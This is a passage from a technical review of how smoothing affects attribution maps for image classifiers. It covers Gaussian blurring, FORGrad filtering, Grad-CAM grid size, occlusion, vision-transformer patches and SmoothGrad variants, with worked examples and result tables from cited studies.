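This works only if the signs carry information. On ResNets, blurring improved integrated gradients but not input times gradient. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, which centres the inputs to a layer around zero. After centring, the sign of an input no longer indicates whether it supports the class, and the information moves into constants that input times gradient leaves out. They tested this on a VGG19 with batch normalisation, and the systematic improvement disappeared there too. This is good evidence for their explanation, because VGG19's design is otherwise the same with and without batch normalisation.

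They also compared the blurred maps with Grad-CAM image by image. The table gives the rank correlation between the two methods' localisation scores in the Grid Pointing Game.

| σ (pixels) | Integrated gradients, VGG19 | Integrated gradients, ResNet152 | Input times gradient, VGG19 | Input times gradient, ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no blur | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
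| 16 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 32 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

A high correlation means that the two methods succeed and fail on the same images, but they may still mark different places. Agreement with Grad-CAM was greatest at σ = 16 or 32 pixels, whereas localisation on VGG19 kept improving up to 64 pixels.

A σ of 64 pixels is very wide for a 224-pixel photograph. At this width, two equal spots merge into one peak unless they are more than 128 pixels apart, and the kettle and stove in the kitchen example had already merged at σ = 30 pixels. Such a wide kernel is acceptable in this test because the test only measures which quarter of the image contains the evidence. Its results don't support using the same blur to claim that a classifier relied on something as small as a dog's ear.

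Even when each photograph fills a quarter of the image, blurring spreads some attribution across the borders. If all the attribution were positive and spread evenly over the correct photograph, the widest kernel would lower that photograph's share from 100% to about 80%. Rao and colleagues found slightly lower scores in DiFull after blurring.

They offer a reason for blurring that doesn't depend on the test. In networks like these, the input-times-gradient scores add up to the class score, apart from constants. If the network bases each local judgement on a small window of the image, summing the scores within such a window roughly recovers that judgement. The right kernel width would then depend on the size of the network's window rather than the size of the object. This is plausible, but they chose their kernels by trying several sizes, not by measuring the window.

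### Speckle from the pooling layers

Much of what cancels may not be evidence. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) traced part of it to the way convolutional networks shrink their feature maps.

One study split attribution maps into waves of different frequencies and averaged the results over 1,000 images. Gradient maps had much more power at high frequencies than maps from methods that only alter the image and record the output. Tracing the gradient back through a ResNet50 layer by layer showed that high-frequency power jumped wherever the network downsamples.

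Max-pooling, for example, replaces each small window of values with the largest one. If a window contains 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the output is 0.9. The 0.9 then gets the whole gradient and the other three values get zero, whereas average-pooling would give each value a quarter. Repeated over many windows and layers, max-pooling produces a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

An untrained ResNet50 had a similar pattern, so the network doesn't learn it. When Muzellec and colleagues replaced the downsampling steps with average-pooling, high-frequency power fell. Striding, where a layer moves its window by more than one position at a time, also contributes. In a VGG16, max-pooling with a stride of 1 added less high-frequency power than with a stride of 2, though a stride of 4 added no more than a stride of 2.

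Whether the checkerboard is an artefact depends on the size of the change being considered. A tiny change to the 0.8 has no effect on the output, so its gradient is correctly zero. Raising it by 0.2 changes the output, which the zero gradient doesn't predict. Muzellec and colleagues tested how well the gradient predicts the network's output when the image changes. Removing high frequencies from the gradient made the prediction only slightly worse, while replacing the gradient with zeros, a shuffled copy or random noise made it much worse. They conclude that the high frequencies carry little information. That seems fair for changes of the size they tested, but for infinitesimal changes the full gradient is exact by definition.

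### Choosing the cut-off

Their remedy, FORGrad, removes all waves above a cut-off frequency from the gradient before the rest of the attribution method runs. They call the cut-off σ, but it is a frequency, so a larger value means less smoothing. For gradient times input on ResNet50, the best value was 10, on a scale where 224 leaves the gradient unfiltered. A 224-pixel image can't contain more than 112 cycles, so the number probably gives the full width of the frequency band. If so, the filter keeps waves of about 45 pixels or longer and is roughly like a Gaussian blur with σ = 8 pixels. If the number is instead in cycles per image, the comparable σ is 4 pixels.

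Unlike a Gaussian, a sharp cut-off turns a single bright pixel into a bump surrounded by ripples, some of them negative. Taking absolute values then turns the negative ripples into new peaks. The guarantee that smoothing never raises a peak doesn't cover this kind of filter.

Muzellec and colleagues choose the cut-off separately for each network and each attribution method, using the insertion and deletion tests. Insertion adds pixels to an empty image, highest-scoring first, and measures how quickly the network recognises the class. Deletion removes pixels in the same order and measures how quickly recognition fails. The faithfulness score is insertion minus deletion, so higher is better. They use the cut-off with the highest average score on 1,280 images. The results below are for ResNet50 on another 1,280 images.

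| Method | No filter | Filter on the finished map | Filter on the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

VarGrad, which rates each pixel by how much its gradient varies between noisy copies of the image, scores high without a filter, and filtering does not improve its score. Grad-CAM scores 0.31 without a filter.

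Filtering the gradient usually works better than filtering the finished map. For gradient times input, one likely reason is that multiplying by the photograph after filtering brings back its fine texture, so the order changes the map. SmoothGrad only averages gradients, and averaging and filtering give the same result in either order. Its difference of 0.05 therefore probably comes from removing the signs, as in the three-pixel example, or from a different cut-off.

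Muzellec and colleagues tune the cut-off on insertion minus deletion, the same score they then report as improved, so the gain could come from overfitting. They respond that they measured the improvement on images not used for tuning and also used other metrics. Testing on separate images addresses the overfitting concern in most cases, but on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, the score of integrated gradients fell from 0.11 to 0.07 after filtering. Testing on new images also can't show whether insertion minus deletion is the right score to maximise.

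The other metrics give less support than the main score. Stability improved for most methods, with the plain gradient's error falling from 0.67 to 0.53. But blurring makes a map change less when the image changes, whatever the map marks, and a uniform map would be perfectly stable. The third metric, μFidelity, removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the sets with higher attribution cause larger drops in the model's output. It hardly changed, going from 0.40 to 0.39 for the plain gradient, and its best cut-off was often different. Muzellec and colleagues reply that μFidelity favours fine-grained maps, since randomly scattered pixels scored 0.31 and random blobs only 0.14.

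The insertion test may have the opposite bias, because a smooth map inserts compact patches, and a patch of fur may be easier to recognise than the same number of scattered pixels. When Muzellec and colleagues filled the removed areas with random noise instead of a constant value, they reported the two tests separately. For the plain gradient, filtering raised the insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37 but made deletion slightly worse, from 0.08 to 0.09. SmoothGrad's overall gain shrank from 0.14 to 0.03. In their control experiment, random blobs got −0.02 for faithfulness and random scattered pixels got 0.04, so compactness alone doesn't raise the score. However, most random blobs miss the part of the object that matters, so the control doesn't show whether compactness helps when a map highlights the right place.

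I would therefore treat the selected cut-off as the width that suits this test. A matched filter's width depends on the signal and the noise, and neither is used to choose the cut-off here.

### A coarse grid is also a kernel

Grad-CAM users set σ only indirectly, by choosing a layer, which determines the size of the grid. On a 224-pixel image, the cells are 16 pixels wide in the last convolutional layer of VGG and 32 pixels wide in that of a ResNet. Enlarging the grid by bilinear interpolation spreads each cell's value with tent-shaped weights, whose standard deviation is the cell width divided by √6, or 6.5 pixels for VGG and 13 pixels for a ResNet. The true smoothing is wider, because each cell already depends on a much larger area of the image.

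The highest point of a map enlarged in this way always lies at the centre of a cell. With 32-pixel cells, that point can be up to 16 pixels from the evidence both horizontally and vertically, even if the method picks the right cell. The pointing game described earlier allows an error of only 15 pixels.

Unlike a Gaussian blur, a grid also gives results that depend on where its lines fall. Suppose we average the kitchen map over cells of 4 × 4 pixels. If the kettle's sharp spot is in the middle of a cell, that cell averages 0.73, and the stove's highest cell averages about 0.39. If we move the grid by two pixels in each direction, so that the spot falls on a corner, it is split among four cells, which average 0.36 each. The stove's highest cell still averages at least 0.38, so the peak moves to the stove. With cells of 16 × 16 pixels, the peak is on the stove wherever the lines fall. Shift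 invariance, one of the axioms of scale-space, rules out this dependence on grid position.

Changing the layer changes the map a great deal. Across seven convolutional networks, Rao and colleagues found that Grad-CAM localised poorly except near the final layer. At the input, it highlighted edges in all four photographs, and its typical score was below the 25% that an evenly spread map would get. Integrated gradients and input-times-gradient improved steadily towards the final layer, where they did about as well as Grad-CAM.

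This comparison can't isolate the effect of the grid, because a deeper layer has larger cells and also leaves less of the network to explain. But integrated gradients localise about as well as Grad-CAM both when computed at the final layer and when computed at the input and widely blurred. Grad-CAM's good localisation therefore probably comes more from where it is computed and how coarse it is than from its formula.

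A coarser attribution map is not always better. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses attribution to find the regions of training images that influenced a later prediction. In a ResNet-18 example, the maps became smoother in deeper layers but kept highlighting the same dog. At the last layer, the high scores spread over a larger part of the image.

*Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI* (Mundhenk, Chen and Friedland, 2019) avoids choosing a single layer by averaging five maps, one at each of ResNet-50's grid sizes, from 112 × 112 cells down to 7 × 7. It computes each map from the strength and variability of the network's activations, not from gradients. To evaluate the maps, Mundhenk and colleagues retrained the network on images that kept only the highest-scoring pixels, and again on images with those pixels removed. A good map gives high accuracy in the first case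 and low accuracy in the second.

At the finest grid, most of the statistics tested were about as good as a random map, and deeper layers gave better maps. Giving the later, coarser grids more weight raised the combined score from 1.15 to 1.30. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that uses only the coarse grid, scored 1.37 alone and 1.44 when multiplied by the five-grid map. The coarse map therefore accounted for most of the score, and the finer grids added a little.

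### Right box, wrong outline

A coarse map can also look better or worse depending on how precise the question is. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks, seven of them vision transformers or related designs. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to exchange information between them.

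On three of these networks, Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT-v2, Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the object's bounding box in every image. But the boxes are large and usually central, and a random point also falls inside about 60% of the time. Nishankar and colleagues then measured the share of attribution inside the object's exact outline, which was only 51%, 60% and 55% for the same networks, compared with 18% for a random map.

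The grid accounts for part of this loss. The average object covers 18% of the image, so a square object of that size would be about 95 pixels on a side. If a perfect map of such an object were averaged over 32-pixel cells and enlarged again, roughly three quarters of its total would remain inside the outline. The measured shares are lower, so either the maps must also have highlighted other places or other parts of the network must have spread the scores.

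Grid size alone doesn't determine where Grad-CAM's peak falls. EfficientViT's last layer also has 7 × 7 cells, but the peak fell inside the box in only 70% of images for the smaller version and 55% for the larger. The shares inside the outline were 39% and 27%. In this network, every cell receives information from the whole image, and the features vary much less from place to place than Swin's. A cell in the top left corner therefore doesn't necessarily represent the top left of the photograph, and interpolation can't restore that correspondence.

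### Occlusion patches

Occlusion covers part of the image with a blank square, records how much the class score drops, and repeats this at many positions. The width of the square acts as a kernel width. If every pixel contributed independently to the score, the drop would be the sum of the contributions under the square. Giving each pixel the average drop of all the squares that cover it would blur these contributions a second time. The combined blur would have a standard deviation equal to the square's width divided by √6, or about 6.5 pixels for a square 16 pixels wide.

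Real networks don't add up pixels independently, so using a larger square can do more than blur the map. Suppose a classifier recognises the kettle from either its handle or its spout. A small square covers only one of them, so the score stays high and the map is blank. A square large enough to cover both makes the score drop sharply, which gives the map a strong peak that no blurring of the blank map could produce.

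For occlusion, Rao and colleagues used squares 16 pixels wide on the image and 5 cells wide at later layers. On VGG19, the squares span 16 of a photograph's 224 pixels at the input, but 5 of its 14 cells at the later layer. In DiFull, occlusion localised slightly worse at the later layers, which they attribute to the squares overlapping more with neighbouring photographs.

### Patches in vision transformers

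Vision transformers divide their input into a grid of patches. For a 224-pixel image, ViT-B/16 uses a 14 × 14 grid of 16-pixel patches. Computing a Grad-CAM map from this model requires rebuilding a spatial grid first. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which arranges the 196 patch representations in a 14 × 14 square and enlarges it by bilinear interpolation.

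*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) lists many representations that researchers have used in place of convolutional feature maps, including patch embeddings, attention matrices and attention outputs. Two maps called Grad-CAM can therefore differ for the same transformer, even when their grids are the same size.

Pixel-level gradient maps also show the patch grid. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, the maps for ViT-B/16 had visible blocks, with scores often nearly uniform inside each patch, even though SmoothGrad had averaged them over 20 noisy copies of the input. The paper's explanation is that the gradient has to pass through the step that turns each patch into one vector, so the patch size limits the resolution.

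Filtering out high frequencies helps less on vision transformers. With FORGrad, the plain gradient's faithfulness on one such model rose only from 0.09 to 0.10, and gradient times input stayed at 0.16, though SmoothGrad rose from 0.11 to 0.17. Muzellec and colleagues point out that vision transformers have no max-pooling. A pattern that repeats every 16 pixels is also fairly coarse, so a blur that removes it removes much of the object's detail too.

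Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, suppress the patch grid without relying on a wide blur. They rotate the photograph by a random angle of up to 20 degrees, compute the attribution, rotate the resulting map back, and average 50 such maps. The object returns to the same place each time, but the patch grid ends up at a different angle, so the average keeps the object and smears the grid.

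On ViT-B/16, DAVE scored 60% on a grid test, compared with 34% for SmoothGrad and 33% for input times gradient. Two patch-level methods scored 48% and 55%. These figures aren't comparable with those of Rao and colleagues, because Wróbel and colleagues describe their grid score as a test of where the highest point falls. Not all of the improvement comes from the rotations, since DAVE also discards part of the gradient and adds noise to the pixels.

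DAVE's advantage over the patch-level methods disappeared on this network when the measure was the share of attribution inside the object's bounding box. DAVE got 79%, and the two patch-level methods got 80% and 81%. A resolution of 16 pixels is evidently enough for a target as large as a bounding box.

*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares models' attention maps with the places people look at in the same images, using eleven blur kernel widths from σ = 0 to 64 pixels on maps 256 pixels wide. Blurring raised the agreement for all four models, by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points of the highest achievable level. The models' ranking was the same with each at its own best width as it was without blurring. This makes the ranking fairly trustworthy, although agreement with human gaze isn't evidence of what a model used.

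*Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) uses attention maps to find the object that a phrase refers to. Gaussian smoothing helped at almost every width and kernel size tried, but leaving it out lowered performance by only 1.9% from the best setting.

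## SmoothGrad: averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image

SmoothGrad averages each pixel's gradient over many slightly different versions of the photograph. Unlike blurring a finished map, this does not mix the scores of neighbouring pixels.

### The procedure and its two settings

To make a SmoothGrad map, a program adds independent Gaussian noise to every colour channel of every pixel and computes the gradient of the class score at the noisy image. It repeats this $n$ times with fresh noise and averages the results:

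$$\hat M(x)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla S(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Here $S$ is the class score, $\nabla S$ is the list of its derivatives with respect to the intensities, and the identity matrix $I$ means the noise values are independent. Smilkov and colleagues express σ as a percentage of the gap between the image's lowest and highest intensity. If a photograph uses the full range from 0 to 255, 10% noise has σ = 25.5.

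Smilkov et al. developed SmoothGrad after tracking the gradient at a single pixel as they gradually added a small amount of random noise to the whole photograph. The change was too small for a person to notice, and the network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixel's red, green and blue values changed considerably. They argued that if the gradient fluctuates this much between images that look identical, a local average should be more meaningful than the gradient at any one image.

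Most of the SmoothGrad tests used Inception v3, a convolutional network for classifying photographs. Noise of 10% to 20% seemed to balance the sharpness of the map against the structure of the original image, though the best level varied between photographs. The maps became smoother as the number of copies, $n$, increased, but changed little beyond 50.

Smilkov and colleagues chose the noise level and the number of copies by eye, because they considered the quantitative evaluation of such maps an unsolved problem. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than plain gradients or integrated gradients, meaning that the highlights lay on the object and not the background. A map can meet this standard by highlighting what a person would pick out, even if the network didn't use it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still uses similar settings,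 with noise of 5% to 20% and about 50 copies, based on the 2017 advice and its own visual comparison.

Increasing the number of noisy copies, $n$, only brings the average gradient closer to its expected value, while the noise level, σ, determines what that expected value is. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) defines the finite average and the expected value separately.

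### A scale-space over possible images

Let $u$ stand for a whole noise image and $g(u;\sigma^2)$ for its Gaussian density. The expected value of the map at pixel $i$ is

$$\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(x+\varepsilon)\right]=\int\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(x+u)\,g(u;\sigma^2)\,du=\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\int S(x+u)\,g(u;\sigma^2)\,du=\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}(g*S)(x).$$

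The middle step moves the derivative outside the integral. For this step, Sarpong and Commey require the score to be locally integrable and its gradient to grow no faster than a polynomial. The last step uses the Gaussian's symmetry to write the integral as a convolution. SmoothGrad therefore estimates the exact gradient of a smoothed score, which is the average score the network gives to noisy copies of the image.

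The smoothed scores form a scale-space in which each position is an entire image. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 intensities, so this space has 150,528 dimensions, and $t=\sigma^2$ is a variance in squared units of intensity. The usual axioms apply. For example, smoothing twice with 10% noise equals smoothing once with 14% noise. Non-enhancement also holds, so if an image has a higher smoothed score than all similar images, that score cannot rise as σ increases.

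These extrema are images, though, while the peak of an attribution map is the largest of 150,528 slopes at one fixed image. No axiom restricts which slope is largest or prevents another from exceeding it as σ grows.

SmoothGrad's averaging does not depend on which pixels are neighbours. Suppose we shuffle the pixels of a photograph in some fixed way and add a step to the network that puts them back in order. Shuffling doesn't change the distribution of independent noise, so for any σ the new SmoothGrad map is the old one with its pixels shuffled. Blurring the finished map would give a different result for the shuffled photograph, because a blur mixes neighbouring pixels and shuffling changes which pixels are neighbours.

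A linear model shows how SmoothGrad differs from blurring the gradient map. If $S(x)=w\cdot x+b$, the gradient is $w$ for every image, so the average is also $w$ for every noise level σ. If the weights alternate between +1 and −1 from pixel to pixel, the SmoothGrad map stays a checkerboard however much noise we add, while a Gaussian blur of a few pixels would erase it.

Averaging changes the gradient only where the gradient differs between noisy copies. Many vision networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. The score of a simple ReLU network, before any conversion to probabilities, is made of linear pieces, each with a constant gradient. SmoothGrad averages these gradients, weighting each by the probability that a noisy copy lands on its piece.

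Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, came to a conclusion that seems to contradict the convolution formula: that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth. They expanded the average as a series in σ, which begins

$$\mathbb E[\nabla S(x+\varepsilon)]=\nabla S(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla^2(\nabla S)(x)+\dots$$

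where $\nabla^2$ adds up the second derivatives over all the intensities. They saw no term in the series that corresponds to smoothing. But the diffusion equation produces exactly this series, so the extra terms are the smoothing, written out one order at a time. The expansion is still useful for showing when σ makes no difference. If the score is linear or quadratic in the intensities, every term after the first is zero.

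Blurring a map with σ = 1 pixel gives the central pixel about 16% of the total weight, more than any other pixel. SmoothGrad's average is less local, because the noisy copies hardly ever land near the original photograph. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 intensities, so at 15% noise a copy lies about 0.15 × √150,528 ≈ 58 intensity ranges away in straight-line distance, and this distance varies by less than 1% between copies. SmoothGrad therefore describes how the network responds to visibly noisy photographs.

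### A ranking that flips with the noise level

Suppose a model looks at only two pixels, and intensities run from −0.5 to 0.5, so that σ = 0.1 means 10% noise. Let the score be

$$S(x)=\sin(10x_1)+4\sin(x_2),$$

and let both pixels be mid-grey, $x=0$. The derivatives are $10\cos(10x_1)$ and $4\cos(x_2)$, which equal 10 and 4 at this image. For Gaussian noise, the average of $\cos(k\varepsilon)$ is $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$, so the averaged gradients are

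$$10\,e^{-50\sigma^2}\quad\text{and}\quad 4\,e^{-\sigma^2/2}.$$

| Noise level σ | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 10.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.05 | 8.82 | 4.00 |
| 0.10 | 6.07 | 3.98 |
| 0.15 | 3.25 | 3.96 |
| 0.20 | 1.35 | 3.92 |

The two are equal when $\sigma^2=\ln(2.5)/49.5$, or σ ≈ 0.136. Pixel 1 ranks higher at 10% noise and pixel 2 ranks higher at 20%, so the order reverses within the range that Smilkov and colleagues recommend. If pixel 1 is on the kettle and pixel 2 is on the stove, the peak of the map moves from the kettle to the stove as the noise increases, without any blurring in the image plane.

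Both rankings are valid, because which pixel matters more depends on the size of the change. Raising an intensity by 0.05 changes the score by 0.48 for pixel 1 and 0.20 for pixel 2. Raising it by 0.3 changes the score by 1.18 for pixel 2 but only 0.14 for pixel 1, because the fast sine has reversed direction by then.

Integration by parts turns this into a general interpretation of SmoothGrad:

$$\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(x+\varepsilon)\right]=\frac{\mathbb E\left[\varepsilon_i\,S(x+\varepsilon)\right]}{\sigma^2}.$$

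The right-hand side is the slope of the best-fitting straight line when the score of the noisy copy is plotted against the noise at pixel $i$. The map peaks at the pixel where the score changes most per unit of brightness when all the pixels vary by about σ. A localisation claim based on a SmoothGrad map is therefore incomplete without the noise level, just as one based on a blurred map is incomplete without the kernel width.

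### Gradient and noise as a band-pass filter

The example works because the score oscillates at different rates as the two intensities change. Consider a sine with frequency $k$, such as $k=10$ for pixel 1. Taking the gradient multiplies its amplitude by $k$, which favours fast oscillations. Averaging over noise multiplies it by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$, which suppresses them. The product

$$k\,e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$$

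is greatest at $k=1/\sigma$ and falls away on both sides.

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, describe gradient and noise together as a band-pass filter, which lets through mainly the frequencies in one band. The band is centred on $k=10$ at σ = 0.1 and on $k=5$ at σ = 0.2. The plain gradient has no upper limit on frequency, which they offer as one reason plain gradient maps look scattered. Changing σ moves the band, so maps at different noise levels can disagree even though each is an accurate average.

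Even the sign of a pixel's attribution can depend on the noise level σ. If a pixel contributes $\sin(10x)-4\sin(x)$ to the class score, its averaged gradient at $x=0$ is positive below σ ≈ 0.136 and negative above it. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour show such sign changes in SmoothGrad maps of a ResNet-50.

These frequencies describe how fast the score oscillates as a pixel's intensity changes, and they need not be related to fine detail in the image plane. The checkerboard model above, for example, has very fine spatial detail, but its score is linear in each pixel's intensity. This leaves open why SmoothGrad usually removes the speckle from a map.

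Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that in photographs, where neighbouring intensities are strongly correlated, a network whose score changes abruptly with intensity will also have more fine spatial detail in its gradient map. To test this, they trained networks that differed only in how closely a smooth activation function approximated the sharp corner of ReLU. They used three image collections, one of them at two sizes, and repeated the training ten times for each. On average, networks with a sharper corner in the activation function had finer detail in their gradient maps.

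This supports the idea that averaging out abrupt changes in intensity space also removes speckle from the image plane. Trained networks tend to show this effect on natural images, but its strength depends on the network.

Rao and colleagues tried SmoothGrad on the grid test described earlier, in which a good map puts its positive scores in the right photograph. They used noise from 1% to 30% and 15 copies per image. Even with the best setting, SmoothGrad localised clearly worse than blurring the finished map, except for input times gradient on ResNet-18, where blurring did not help. SmoothGrad's indirect route may also explain this gap, because it can cancel a pixel's score only against the scores that the same pixel receives in other copies, while a wide blur can cancel it against its neighbours' scores.

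### Averaging squared gradients

A common variant, SmoothGrad-Squared, squares each derivative before averaging. Write $G$ for the derivative at one pixel in a randomly chosen noisy copy. The mean of a square is always the square of the mean plus the variance:

$$\mathbb E[G^2]=\bigl(\mathbb E[G]\bigr)^2+\operatorname{Var}(G).$$

SmoothGrad estimates only $\mathbb E[G]$. VarGrad, the variant that did well without filtering in the tests by Muzellec and colleagues, keeps only the variance. SmoothGrad-Squared adds the squared mean and the variance, and the variance can dominate. In the example with two sines, these two parts at σ = 0.2 are as follows:

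| | Squared mean | Variance | SmoothGrad-Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 1.8 | 48.2 | 50.0 |
| Pixel 2 | 15.4 | 0.01 | 15.4 |

SmoothGrad ranks pixel 2 first at this noise level, but the squared variant ranks pixel 1 first, almost entirely because pixel 1's derivative varies so much between noisy copies.

Including the variance helps in some cases. Suppose a pixel contributes $\cos(10x)$ to the score and its intensity is 0, where that contribution is at its maximum. Its plain gradient is zero. SmoothGrad also gives it zero at every σ, because the positive slopes on one side cancel the negative slopes on the other. The squared variant gives it $50(1-e^{-200\sigma^2})$, which is about 43 at σ = 0.1. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour note more generally that averaging with symmetric noise misses any part of the score that responds in the same way to brightening and darkening.

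Averaged squares have a less definite meaning than averaged gradients, because a high value can come from a pixel that consistently raises the score or from one whose influence reverses from copy to copy. They are also no longer the gradient of a smoothed score. Taking absolute values before averaging has the same drawback, as Sarpong and Commey point out. A linear model's gradient doesn't vary between copies, so its VarGrad map is blank however strongly the model depends on a pixel.

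Squaring doesn't remove the dependence on σ either. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour offer a proof that SmoothGrad-Squared can give contradictory results as the noise level changes. They give each pixel a single frequency ω, measured in cycles, and score it by $\omega^2e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$, so the pixel with the higher frequency scores higher at small σ and the one with the lower frequency scores higher at large σ. The formula isn't exact for averaged squares. For instance, the two sines have averaged squares of $50(1+e^{-200\sigma^2})$ and $8(1+e^{-2\sigma^2})$, so pixel 1 scores higher at every noise level.

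Their conclusion is nevertheless correct, and a different example proves it. Let the score rise steeply with pixel 1 only while its intensity is close to the present value of 0, with slope $10\,e^{-x_1^2/(2\times0.05^2)}$, and let it rise with pixel 2 at a constant slope of 5. The averaged squares are then

$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{1+800\sigma^2}}\quad\text{and}\quad 25.$$

Pixel 1's SmoothGrad value falls from 33 at 10% noise to 17 at 20%, while the other pixel's is 25 at both levels. Their order reverses at σ ≈ 0.137 because, as the noise increases, more of the copies fall where the score no longer responds to pixel 1.

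### Choosing a noise level, or averaging over all of them

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour propose two remedies for this inconsistency. One is a rule for choosing σ. They compare the shape of the filter with the classifier's own spectrum and choose the noise level at which the two are most similar, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Nobody can compute the spectrum of a large network directly, but their formula reduces the similarity to a quantity proportional to

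$$\sigma^{5/2}\;\mathbb E[G^2],$$

which a program can estimate at each noise level. The power of σ compensates for the shrinking of the filter as σ grows, much as Lindeberg multiplies the Laplacian by σ² before comparing scales. The program can make the choice for a whole dataset, for one image or for one pixel.

The rule relies on the inexact formula. For the fast sine, the averaged square levels off at 50 while $\sigma^{5/2}$ keeps growing, so there is no best σ. A maximum exists only if the gradients shrink quickly enough as the noise increases. ResNet-50 has a maximum, but Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour look for it by fading out the photograph as they add noise. They consider adding noise alone unsuitable for finding it.

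They also measure noise in an unusual unit. As noise increases, ResNet-50's predictions on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, first become less certain and then more certain. They set σ = 1 at the level just before this reversal, so the σ of 0.5 they select for one photograph does not mean noise of 50% of the intensity range.

The other remedy, SpectralLens, averages the squared maps over all noise levels from 0 to 1 in these units. A companion map, ArgLens, records the noise level at which each pixel's averaged square is largest.

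The table gives scores on the deletion test for ImageNet (lower is better). The fixed σ is 10% of the intensity range.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, fixed σ | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, fixed σ | 0.157 | 0.209 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, σ chosen for each image | 0.187 | 0.170 |
| SpectralLens (squares averaged over σ) | 0.169 | 0.149 |

On the vision transformer, both remedies improve on the fixed noise level. Insertion, where higher is better, also rises from 0.375 with the fixed σ to 0.412 with the chosen one. On ResNet-50, however, the fixed 10% has the best deletion score and the chosen σ has the worst of the four. This counts against the claim by Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour that the rule brings consistency without compromising performance. On Food101, a collection of photographs of dishes, they report that the chosen σ did better than the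 fixed one, which they attribute to its ability to adapt to the dataset.

The comparison between the first two rows is less informative than it looks. For unsquared methods, pixels are ranked by the negative of the averaged gradient, so a pixel that strongly raises the score when it gets brighter is ranked last. Squaring removes the sign, and some of its apparent benefit, including a rise in insertion on the transformer from 0.230 to 0.375, may come from that rather than from the variance term.

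Averaging over σ gives everyone who uses the same range the same map, but it doesn't settle the disagreement between noise levels, because the map now depends on the range chosen. In the last example, averaging the squares evenly over noise levels from 0 to 0.2 gives 43 for pixel 1 and 25 for pixel 2, while averaging from 0 to 1 gives 14 and 25. The order reverses when the upper limit passes about 0.46.

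Averaging also hides disagreement between noise levels. A pixel that scores high at every noise level and one that scores high only at low noise can receive the same average. The ArgLens map recovers part of this information, and Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour recommend reading it together with the average. However, it gives only the best noise level for each pixel, not the levels at which one pixel's score passes another's. Maps at several values of σ, placed side by side, would show this directly.

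*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) combines noise levels in a method called Reveal-IG. The method starts with heavy noise around a uniform average image. Over 50 steps, it moves the centre of the noise towards the photograph and reduces the noise to a small final σ. At each step, it estimates how the network's expected score changes with each pixel's mean and noise level, and credits that change to the pixel. The credits add up to the total change in expected score, as with integrated gradients. But the endpoint is the average score over noisy copies of the photograph rather than the photograph's own score, so the user still has to choose a final σ.

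They compared fixed values of the final σ with a rule that chooses, for each image, the largest σ at which the expected class score is still at least 95% of its value without noise. The results below are for ResNet-50, with σ converted to an approximate percentage of the intensity range.

| Final σ | Insertion minus deletion | Share of positive attribution inside the object's outline |
|---|---|---|
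| 0.1% | 0.104 | 54% |
| 1.4% | 0.170 | 58% |
| 6% | 0.196 | 60% |
| 11% | 0.196 | 61% |
| 23% | 0.170 | 60% |
| Chosen for each image | 0.191 | 61% |

The rule does no better than a fixed 6% or 11%, given margins of error of about 0.008 for the faithfulness score and 1.5 percentage points for the share. Murphy and Shrestha used a fixed value in their main experiments. Average results change little between 6% and 11%, but the peak could still move in individual photographs.

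*AdaptGrad* (2024) adapts how the noisy copies are sampled. It argues that σ almost entirely determines how much noise SmoothGrad removes from a gradient, and that some noise remains even in the theoretical limit. The linear checkerboard shows that what remains may correctly describe the model.

### What smoothing costs in faithfulness

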